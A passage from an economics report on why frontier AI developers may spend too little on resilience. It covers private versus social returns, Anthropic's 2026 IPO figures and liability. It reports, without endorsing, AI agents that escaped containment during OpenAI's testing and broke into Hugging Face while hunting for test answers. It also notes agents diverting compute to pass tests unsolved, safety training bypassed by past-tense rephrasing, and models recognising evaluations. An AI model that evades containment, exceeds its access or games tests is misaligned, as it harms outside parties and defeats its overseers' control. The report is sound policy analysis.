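# Why frontier AI developers may invest too little in robustness and resilience: private and social returns

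## How do private and social returns to resilience differ?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They largely decide for themselves how much to spend on keeping their systems from failing and on limiting the damage when they do. The argument that they will spend too little rests on ordinary economics. A developer pays the full cost of this work but receives only part of the benefit, because many of the people a failure would hurt are neither its owners nor its customers. It therefore stops investing when another dollar would return less than a dollar to the company, even though that dollar would still return more than a dollar to society.

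### What resilience consists of

Resilience means a developer's whole capacity to prevent, contain and recover from failures. For a company that builds frontier models it includes:

- security of the model weights, the numbers that training produces (anyone who copies them has the model);
- containment of agents under test, agents being AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves;
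- testing before release, including red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weak points;
- monitoring of what a model does, and what people do with it, once it is in use;
- alignment research, which aims at models that pursue the goals their developers intend;
- incident response, meaning staff and procedures ready to limit the damage;
- the ability to withdraw a model when a fault comes to light.

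A developer can give up the last of these by its own choice. As Bengio (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, points out, nobody has a practical way to roll back access to a model once its weights are public. (Yoshua Bengio chaired that report, which 96 experts wrote with advisers from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.)

Robustness, one component of resilience, is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended under attack, misuse or unfamiliar conditions. Alignment research and testing serve it most directly. The other items on the list matter because robustness is incomplete. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second edition of the same report that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable, and give the example of harmful requests that get through a model's safety training when the user rephrases them in the past tense.

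They use "resilience" more broadly, to mean the ability of whole societies to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from AI. Offline backups and screening synthetic DNA orders would count. Developers mostly don't control those measures, but the incentive problem is much the same, because the benefits spread so widely that each party may leave the spending to others.

### Who receives the benefit

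The private return on an investment is the benefit to the company that pays for it. For resilience, this comes mostly from avoiding problems such as lawsuits, fines, lost customers and a damaged reputation. The social return is the benefit to everyone, including the company. The two differ when there is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

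Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, use car brakes to illustrate the difference between private and social returns. In 2018 a possible brake fault led to a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens. A failure could have hurt the people in the car, who had some dealings with the company, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had none. Harm to pedestrians and other drivers is a negative externality, and the protection they get from better brakes is a positive one. The manufacturer does not bear the full cost of that harm or receive the full value of that protection, so Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing the harm and providing the protection.

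Customers are in a stronger position than bystanders because they can pay less for a dangerous product, refuse to buy it, or sue. On this view, companies would invest the right amount in safety if markets worked well and buyers and sellers knew exactly how much harm to expect from a product. Liability law and regulation exist partly to make up for markets that fall short. Askell and colleagues think that market pressure, liability law and regulation are all weaker for AI than for most products, mainly because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and regulators also struggle to.

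Several items on the list above produce benefits that the developer doesn't capture. Containment, for example, also protects other firms. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as a case of one firm's agents imposing costs on another. Testing produces knowledge that others can use. A benchmark, a standard test that lets outsiders compare models, helps everyone who has to decide whether to trust one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) supposes that a benchmark's maker captures only a fraction α of its social value, where α is below 1. The maker therefore stops investing when α times the marginal value equals the marginal cost, which is earlier than society would want, since the socially best stopping point is where the full marginal value equals the marginal cost. Published alignment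 research is probably similar, since rivals can use it without paying for it.

An AI developer may not capture the full benefit of its safety investment even when only its customers are affected. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency suffers the loss. The supplier can reduce such errors by collecting more safety training data, and it recovers some of the expense through the access fees it negotiates. But the agencies keep part of the gain, so the supplier may invest too little even to maximize the industry's total profits. The analysis covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

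### A formula for the gap

A small model shows how far apart the two stopping points can lie. Suppose that a developer spends an amount r on resilience, and that the probability of a serious failure is then

p(r) = p₀·e^(−kr)

Here p₀ is the probability with no spending at all, and k measures how fast spending brings it down. Each further dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before. Someone who counts a loss L if the failure happens will want to keep the total of spending and expected loss, r + p₀·e^(−kr)·L, as small as possible. One more dollar costs a dollar and saves k·p₀·e^(−kr)·L in expected loss. The best place to stop is where the saving has fallen to exactly one dollar, which gives

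r = ln(k·p₀·L)/k

The developer makes the same calculation with its own loss, l, in place of society's loss, L. Subtracting one answer from the other leaves a gap of

ln(L/l)/k

The following numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Let p₀ be 10 per cent and k be 0.5 per $1 billion spent. A failure would cost society $500 billion, of which the developer would bear $50 billion.

| | If society chose | If the developer chose |
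|---|---|---|
| Loss counted | $500bn | $50bn |
| Spending on resilience | $6.4bn | $1.8bn |
| Remaining probability of failure | 0.4% | 4% |
| Expected loss to society | $2bn | $20bn |
| Spending plus expected loss to society | $8.4bn | $21.8bn |

With no spending, the last line would be $50 billion, so the developer's self-interested spending removes more than half of the risk. Yet once it has spent $1.8 billion, the next dollar would still reduce society's expected losses by ten dollars. The developer has no financial reason to spend that dollar, because only one of the ten dollars saved would be its own.

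In this model, if both the developer and society would spend something, the gap depends on the ratio of their losses and the effectiveness of the spending, not on the starting probability p₀. A developer that bears a tenth of the loss then leaves ten times the risk that society would accept. If its own loss fell below $20 billion, it would spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

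The approach comes from the economics of computer security, where Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb introduced a similar calculation in 2002, also assuming diminishing returns. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates their result that, for the two families of curves they studied, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. The same limit applies to the exponential curve used here. The developer's best spending of $1.8 billion is close to 37 per cent of its expected loss of $5 billion, while society's $6.4 billion is only 13 per cent of an expected $50 billion. So even an ideal planner would leave some risk in place and spend much less than the expected loss.

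*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that deploy AI and may suffer a security breach. It writes the expected damage to society as (1+e)·p·L, where p is the probability of a breach, L is the firm's own loss, and e is the harm to outsiders as a multiple of that loss. In the example above, e would be 9. The paper concludes that a firm that ignores e may deploy more capable AI than is best for society. The gap between private and social returns can therefore affect how much risk a company takes on, as well as how much it spends on protection.

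### Complications

The formula compares a dollar spent on resilience with a dollar kept in the bank, but a developer has more attractive uses for its money. Askell and colleagues observe that companies will not invest in responsible development past the point where another use of the money is expected to return more. If a dollar spent on faster development would bring in two, the developer in the example would stop spending on resilience at about $0.45 billion, leaving an 8 per cent risk. Faster development may return this much partly because of first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from reaching the market or a new capability before rivals, and competition may make it more urgent.

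Other considerations push spending up. Many people at these companies care what their products do, and Askell and colleagues call the assumption of pure profit-seeking a kind of worst case that they do not find plausible. Competition can also raise spending on safety. In Tsoy's model, the travel agencies generally invest *more* in safety than would maximise industry profits, apparently because a firm with fewer costly errors gains at its rivals' expense. The same could be true of a frontier developer whose customers can easily leave. If an embarrassing but harmless failure sends them to a competitor, the developer loses more than society does (l exceeds L), and the formula predicts too much spending on preventing that kind of failure. The argument that developers underinvest is therefore strongest for failures that harm people who have no dealings with the company.

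A harder objection is that the risk may not depend so simply on one company's budget. In Pinter's model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised work, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The more capacity agents divert across the whole economy, the more likely a loss that hits every firm. Each investor allows for that possible loss but treats its probability as given, since one firm has very little effect on it. This is a standard externality, and one might expect more spending on checking the agents to correct it.

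Pinter finds that more checking by all firms need not raise welfare. When all firms check more and keep the same computing capacity, agents do more useful work, firms want more labour to go with it, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which restores some of the agents' incentive to divert. However, a small coordinated shift of money from capacity to checking can raise welfare. These are theoretical results about firms that use AI, and some of them depend on the assumptions. Investment in AI capacity is excessive in the version with one industry, but can be too low in an example with two. Still, the results are a reason not to treat every additional safety dollar as a social gain, because the effect depends on what the dollar would otherwise have bought.

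### What would establish underinvestment

"Underinvestment" here means spending less than the social optimum, even if the amount spent is large. If both losses in the example were ten times larger, the developer would choose to spend $6.4 billion and still fall $4.6 billion short of that optimum. A modest budget could be enough where failures would cause small losses or where further spending would achieve nothing. The size of a safety team alone therefore does not show whether a developer is underinvesting.

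A developer is underinvesting if spending another dollar on resilience would reduce the expected loss to everyone by more than a dollar. In the formula, this means k·p·L is greater than 1, where p is the probability of failure that remains after the developer's current spending. Showing this requires estimates of p, the full cost of a failure to everyone (L), and how much further spending would reduce the risk (k). Showing that externalities are the cause also requires an estimate of the developer's own share of the loss, because a company may instead be underinvesting because it misjudges its own interests.

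Computer security offers some evidence on both points. For *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues interviewed senior executives and found that they gave externalities little, if any, weight when setting security budgets. The researchers also examined major breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. The firms raised their security spending sharply after a breach, although the long-term financial damage was usually not significant. Gordon and colleagues read the sudden increases as a sign that firms had been spending too little even when judged by their own costs alone. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) instead emphasises externalities, warning that they may lead to "rational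 underinvestment", in which a firm calculates correctly and still spends less than society would want.

This is an old analogy, but it suggests that the measurement will be hard. Every type of firm in the Maryland team's survey had trouble estimating what future breaches would cost, even with a long record of past breaches to learn from.

There is less evidence for AI itself. Bengio stated in January 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking", and based the case for concern on economic theory and studies of other industries. The theory includes externalities, as with pollution or tobacco, and the potentially long delay between a decision and its consequences. In the same passage, Bengio gave a reason for doubt, which is that a company could lose its users' trust by releasing risky models, so its long-run incentives may be better than short-run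 competition suggests.

A year later Bengio and colleagues listed market failure among the four main kinds of difficulty in managing AI risk. Companies have less reason to invest in safety, they write, when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms fall on third parties. Their example is a system that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent, where the product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim. They add that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals, and that legal liability remains uncertain. They word these claims cautiously, saying that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and what would be best for society. Nobody can put a figure on k because, as they also report, scarce monitoring and incident reporting make it difficult to tell how well current safety practices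 reduce risk.

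## What does a developer gain from speed and from resilience?

A developer that moves quickly can gain revenue, users and a head start on its next model. The losses that resilience prevents are harder to see, and companies rarely publish how they weigh those losses against the gains from speed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closer than most in autumn 2026, when it had to describe its business in a prospectus while preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters reporters reviewed a confidential draft in September. Anthropic filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and filed amendments in November.

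A prospectus is good evidence of the facts about a company because investors can sue over false statements in it. Companies also tend to list every risk their lawyers can think of to avoid being sued, so a warning in a prospectus does not show that managers are seriously worried about it.

### Where first-mover advantage comes from

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a simple model of first-mover advantage in which two firms sell similar AI systems. If one firm releases a period before the other and its product proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market after the rival arrives, where k is more than half. If k is 60 per cent, the early firm's market share is 20 percentage points larger than the late firm's. The economists suggest several reasons why k might exceed one half.

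One gain from speed is data from users, who type in requests, correct the model's answers and show which answers they prefer. The developer can train on this material, which is most valuable for specialised tasks and for unusual requests missing from the original training data. The better model then attracts more users, who supply more data. Choi and colleagues cite reports by the Portuguese and British competition authorities that describe this loop. They also note that other economists have argued the loop is weaker where rivals can obtain similar data, or where a model soon learns most of what it can from user data.

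Switching costs also help a developer keep its customers. An AI agent that has learned a customer's habits, and that other software depends on, is troublesome to replace because the customer must set everything up again. Anthropic's experience suggests that this lock-in is still weak. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of the company's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. The company has been offering discounts to large customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which it would hardly need to do if they were already locked in.

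Rapid growth in customers' spending does not show whether they would stay if a rival had a better model. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), the company's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September 2026, meaning that its customers of a year before were spending about nine times as much. The figure measures how fast demand grew during a boom.

A developer's own models can also speed up its research. If they write code and run experiments better than a rival's models, the developer finishes its next model sooner, and that model widens its lead further. Choi and colleagues call this an intelligence feedback loop. Their evidence is thin and dates from 2024, when Google reported that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic made a stronger claim in a more recent filing. According to thezvi, a newsletter on AI, the core of the company's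 business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Unlike the others, this advantage does not require a release. A developer that tests a finished model for three months before selling it gives up three months of customer data, but its researchers can use the model throughout. On this account, a developer therefore gives up less by being cautious about releasing a model than by being cautious about training it or using it internally. A company can also appear patient to the public while still racing to develop models internally.

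Finally, rising costs limit the number of competitors. Each generation of frontier models has needed far more computing power than the last, so a market of a given size can support fewer developers. A company that falls behind may find it harder to raise the money for another attempt.

### Why short leads can raise the pressure

Anthropic's 2026 results suggest that AI developers leapfrog one another, whereas a strong first-mover advantage would tend to let the leader pull away. Anthropic's revenue rose about 145 per cent in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, but only 45 per cent in the third, to about $16.8 billion. Thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and partly to the quality of OpenAI's Astra, though a summer lull in demand may also have contributed. By late October the newsletter judged Anthropic's new Opus 5.5 clearly the best model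 available, at least until OpenAI's next releases.

This is one commentator's judgement of who led, and the sales figures support it only loosely. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion to $81 billion in October, the first full month after Opus 5.5 appeared. That is growth of about 14 per cent, hardly faster than the third quarter's monthly average of about 13 per cent. Losing the lead seems to have slowed Anthropic's growth somewhat, but regaining it did not bring an obvious surge. Still, at full strength the feedback loops would produce lasting dominance rather than a lead that changes hands within months.

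Mills (2026) observes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that open-weight models can be cheaper to run, and that frontier developers have to keep customers from moving to them. A developer that stops improving its product will find it hard to charge much more than the cost of running a free model.

Short leads can intensify the race by increasing the expected loss from a delay, even though they also make the prize smaller. Suppose that being first with a new capability brings a lasting gain worth V, and that a rival is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next T months. A one-month delay then puts the developer behind with a probability of 1/T, so it expects to lose V/T, in addition to a month's sales. If V is $10 billion, delaying a month for testing brings an expected loss of about $0.4 billion when the rival is up to two years behind, and $3.3 billion, or eight times as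 much, when the rival is up to three months behind.

These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on V. If customers switch to the best model each month, V is close to zero and a developer that loses its place can win it back with its next release. Anthropic's weak contracts suggest that V is small. If early success compounds through faster research, V could be very large. Nobody outside the companies can observe V, and a developer may act on an overestimate of V as readily as on a correct estimate.

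### What Anthropic told investors about speed and safety

Reuters reporters Wang and Soni reviewed the draft prospectus and found that Anthropic linked its revenue directly to new models, because customers use its services more when it releases one. The company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". In an overlapping cadence, work on one model begins before work on another has ended, which leaves no natural gap in which to stop and check. Anthropic kept up this cadence after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September in favour of pacing, or deliberately developing more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. It released a new Opus model ten days after the essay.

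Anthropic also warned in the public version of its IPO filing that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic was less confident about safety in the draft. It described the work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it has to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. It did not disclose what it spends on safety, although it had said earlier that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety in one sample week. But it told investors that reliable, trustworthy and secure AI was "a collective responsibility" and that "the market will reward it".

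The two statements are compatible if the company expects a reward but cannot measure it. A developer can count the revenue that follows a release, but not easily the customers it kept by preventing a failure. When proposals compete for the same money, the one with a visible return has an advantage, even if both are worth the same.

Computing power is one example of the competition for resources. Anthropic uses a single pool of it to serve customers, train new models and support research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.9 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.4 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and internal use. During this time, customers wanted more capacity than the company had.

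Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, almost seven dollars for each dollar spent on serving customers. If unserved customers would have paid similar prices, moving a dollar of computing from them to safety tests could have cost Anthropic several dollars of sales. This ratio is an average, and revenue is not profit, since partners and resellers take a share. Still, safety work can look expensive to a company that is short of capacity. In the illustrative example with a private loss of $50 billion, a developer interested only in profit would spend nothing on resilience once other uses returned more than $2.50 per dollar. Anthropic does spend something, which suggests that it either expects more benefit from safety than that example allows or cares about more than profit. The same figures show that Anthropic denies customers capacity to do research, so sales today are clearly not its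 only priority.

### The listing and the computing bill

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion in total. Estimates of the company's value that day range from about $1.4 trillion at the sale price to $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50. The shares closed at $97.17.

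A price like that depends mostly on future growth. Mint reports that analysts at Goldman Sachs do not expect a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030. A disappointing or late release can therefore immediately reduce the value of the shares and the pay of employees who hold them. Mills writes that Anthropic and OpenAI both face pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. However, outside shareholders cannot force Anthropic to move faster by voting, because its seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share, according to Kahawatungu.

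Amodei answered the concern on the day of the listing. He promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the new money strengthened the company's resolve. The promise goes further than the October filing as thezvi reads it. In that reading, Anthropic accepted outside evaluators but treated slower development as something the whole industry would have to do together.

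The computing bill is the other large source of pressure, and the press has published very different totals for it. One reason, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), is that the October filing left the overall figure blank. Journalists instead added up individual contracts, which do not state comparable amounts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes "at least" $110.0 billion for Amazon but "up to" $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI. In early November, Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) counted only minimum payments to three companies. The overall total appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which draws on the amendment of 10 November.

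| Total | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2bn | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, due even if Anthropic leaves the capacity idle | Sean, early November |
| At least $475bn | Cloud contracts, without leases of chips | Kahn, 26 October |
| At least $518bn | Expected spending over ten years, about 80 per cent of it unavoidable | Reuters on the confidential draft, in IBTimes UK |
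| About $637bn | The contracts named in the October filing, added together | Kahawatungu, October |
| Up to $750bn or $807bn | Cloud contracts and chip leases, including spending that may not happen | Kahn; MarketWatch, in IBTimes UK |
| $900.9bn | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, until 2045 | EconoTimes, on the 10 November amendment |

The last figure is the most complete. Anews reported $895.4 billion on the day of the listing, the total from an earlier version of the filing. About half of the $900.9 billion is due after 2030, and $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026.

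Anthropic owes most of this money whether it releases a model in March or in May, so the cost of a delay is lost revenue. Postponing all of Anthropic's growth by a month, at October's pace, would lower sales over the following year by roughly $10 billion. That probably overstates the effect of a delay, because existing models would keep winning customers in the meantime.

Anthropic could survive a loss of that size. It had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to Thezvi's reading of the filing, before it received some $79 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares. Several bad quarters would be more dangerous, because its fixed payments would continue while flexible customers left. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that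 the company plans for a low-growth case, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, to keep that danger small. Anthropic could therefore afford a brief pause, but its commitments would make a pause riskier the longer it lasted.

### What customers reward and what they cannot see

Businesses that build on a frontier model have reasons to pay for some kinds of resilience. A bank can lose money if the model invents a figure, and a law firm can lose clients if the model leaks their documents. Software companies want a model to behave consistently over time. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by use and can switch to a competitor over even a minor complaint. Thezvi lists concerns about how long Anthropic retains data from one of its models among the reasons for the company's weak third quarter.

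Daniela Amodei, the company's president, builds a general argument on this. As Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* summarises it, no customer asks for a less safe product, and publishing a model's faults works like publishing crash-test results, which reassures buyers and pushes other manufacturers to improve. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. An independent body can crash a car and measure the damage to the dummy, and the car cannot detect the test. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that some capabilities may come to light only after release, and that its models may recognise evaluations, which limits its own ability to judge their safety. Customers are less able to judge it, because they know less than the developer.

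Customers cannot tell how well a developer does other safety work, such as containing its agents during training or watching for people who seek help with weapons. If two products answer their questions equally well, customers have little reason to pay extra for the one with better containment. Anthropic's strong sales to businesses are therefore weak evidence that the market rewards safety as a whole. Many of those businesses buy help with programming and might have chosen Claude for its code alone.

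Security of the model weights is a partial exception. Customers cannot inspect it either, but a developer whose weights were stolen would lose the lead it had spent billions to obtain. The wish to stay ahead therefore gives developers a private reason to spend heavily on this form of resilience.

### What testing is worth to the developer

Choi and colleagues offer a way to set the value of testing against the value of time. They begin with a developer that has no rivals and can sell its product in two periods. It may release at once, or test during the first period and release in the second only if the tests find no danger. Let u be the probability that the product is unsafe, d the probability that testing would reveal this, and l the developer's own loss from a disaster, counted in multiples of one period's profit. If both periods matter equally, testing first is better than releasing at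 once when

u·d·l > 1 − u

The left side is the loss that testing is expected to prevent. The right side is the profit that the developer expects to miss by waiting. With u at 10 per cent and d at 80 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if a disaster would cost the developer more than about 11 periods' profit. If testing caught fewer than half of unsafe products, the developer would release immediately or not at all, rather than wait for testing.

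That last result depends on the assumption that release reveals any danger within one period, after which the developer can withdraw the product. Release is therefore a more accurate test than the laboratory one, and other people bear part of any harm it causes. A developer that could not withdraw its product would not have this reason to hurry.

The model also includes the gains from speed that go to customers, who benefit from a good product and lose something when it comes late. The discussion so far has treated these gains as if they all went to the company. If a disaster would do ten times as much harm to society as to the developer, the developer is too eager to release only when the product's total benefit to everyone is less than ten times the developer's profit from it. A company could even be too slow to release a very useful product with modest risks.

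### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Tsoy's equations show how far the travel agencies and their chatbot supplier may depart from the safety spending that would suit the industry. The supplier first decides how many examples, n, to collect for safety training. It then bargains with each agency separately over the access fee. Each agency chooses how many examples of its own, x, to add, and finally how much to sell. Its cost per unit sold is

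a + b/E^β, where E = x + n^ρ

Here a is the cost that would remain even if the model were perfectly trained, b measures how expensive the model's errors are, and β measures how quickly more data reduces those errors. E is the effective amount of safety data. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the supplier's general examples help less than an agency's examples from its own customers.

An agency adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. This gives it a target of

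E* = (β·b·A/c)^(1/(1+β))

where c is the cost of an example and A is the amount of profit the agency loses for each unit by which its costs rise. If the supplier's data already meet the target, the agency adds nothing.

To maximise the profits of the whole industry, one would use the same formula with a smaller A, because the sales that a safer agency takes from its rivals cancel out for the industry. With m agencies whose services are similar to a degree γ, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the agency's A exceeds the industry's by a factor of

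(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

For five agencies with γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is also 0.5, each agency aims for about 76 per cent more safety data than would be best for the industry's profits. That may still be too little for the public. When the calculation includes travellers' benefit from cheaper and more plentiful services, the same agencies aim for about 4 per cent less than the best amount.

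The supplier's position is different. It bargains for only a fraction s of the gain that its model brings to each agency. As long as the agencies are adding data of their own, it collects

n = (s·m·ρ·c/c′)^(1/(1−ρ))

examples, where c′ is what each one costs the supplier. The best amount for the industry is the same expression with s equal to 1. If s and ρ are both one half, the supplier collects a quarter of that amount. The agencies would jointly gain by paying it to do more, but they bargain one at a time, after it has already made its investment.

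In this range the final product is no less safe, because the agencies make up the difference themselves. But money is wasted, because each agency pays for work that the supplier could have done once for all of them. The supplier determines the final level of safety only when it collects so much data that the agencies add none, and it may then invest less or more than would maximize the industry's profits.

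The supplier keeps a smaller share of the gain when it charges by use than when it charges a flat subscription, because a usage fee adds to an agency's costs on every sale. Tsoy therefore finds that suppliers invest more under subscriptions. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, which give a supplier less incentive to invest.

The model simplifies by assuming that the agencies are identical, that the chatbot gives them only a modest cost advantage, and that extra safety data never makes it less useful. An extension that holds the supplier liable for errors produces similar results. The assumption of a single supplier fits frontier AI least well, because real customers can switch to another developer. The model covers only everyday errors, so its finding about competition applies where the business that pays for the chatbot also suffers from its mistakes.

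## Which costs of a failure fall on others?

Unlike a customer, a bystander cannot demand better terms after a failure. How much of the bystander's loss the developer bears depends on courts, insurers and public opinion, and an incident in July 2026 has begun to test all three.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well several of the company's models could attack computer systems. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have and meant to keep the agents off the internet. Agents got around the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to their test tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

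Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know whose system it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and the company announced its role on 21 July. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how much the agents were communicating. The tests resumed after partial repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warnings.

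The intruders reached some of Hugging Face's internal data and several credentials, though the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News, says they also reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face then had to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that commercial AI tools refused to help because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack, so the company ran an open model on its own machines.

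OpenAI was affected differently. It quarantined the research model, delayed training runs for its most advanced models, brought in outside advisers and devoted more computing power to monitoring. It says its products and its own customers' data were unaffected.

| | Costs described in published reports | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Exposed data and credentials; investigation and repairs | The cost in money; whether OpenAI will provide the $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face requested |
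| OpenAI | Investigation, new security, more monitoring, delayed training, lawsuits | The cost of the delay; any penalties |
| Other developers | Reviews of their own tests; some share of public suspicion | Lost sales; the cost of any new regulation |
| The public | Exposure of customers' data; state investigations | Harm from incidents that developers have not disclosed |

Nobody has published a total for any row. The $100 million is a request rather than an estimate of damage, and Hugging Face wants the computing power to help developers and researchers in general build defences. OpenAI may well have paid more than Hugging Face, because delaying the training of a frontier model is expensive. But OpenAI's spending made its own systems safer, whereas Hugging Face mostly paid to get back to where it had been.

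The outcome also depended on the agents' goal, which was to find test answers. Agents with the same access but a more destructive goal could have done far more harm to Hugging Face and its users. A developer deciding how much to spend on containment should count that possibility too.

### Why liability may not return the loss

If courts made developers pay for all the harm they cause, developers' private losses would be much closer to the losses to society. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in 1984 that liability gives injurers too little incentive to take care when they may escape a lawsuit or cannot pay for all the harm.

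A developer may escape a lawsuit even when the victim knows who is responsible, as happened with Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers, and that he thought cooperation mattered more, according to a Russian account of the interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). Victims who each lose a little have even less reason to sue.

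Other victims may never learn whom to sue. In September Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, described attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. A developer that expects victims to identify it half the time has reason to count only half the damages when deciding how much to invest in robustness.

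The law is unsettled where someone does sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. The group accuses the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), which is close to how economists define the problem. It wants a court order against further intrusions. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

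A 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the hack was the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

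California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 such incidents as violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly attacked Hugging Face, they would owe $3.5 million. Neither sum would matter much to a frontier developer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and accept restrictions on its conduct, which could cost far more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

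Customers' contracts also limit how much they can recover from developers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A business that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million through a faulty model could recover at most $1 million. Anthropic and other developers offer similar terms. They promise to cover customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims for deaths, discrimination or cyberattacks. These terms don't bind outsiders, but outsiders may still find it easier to sue the business that used the model than the company that built it.

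### The judgment-proof problem

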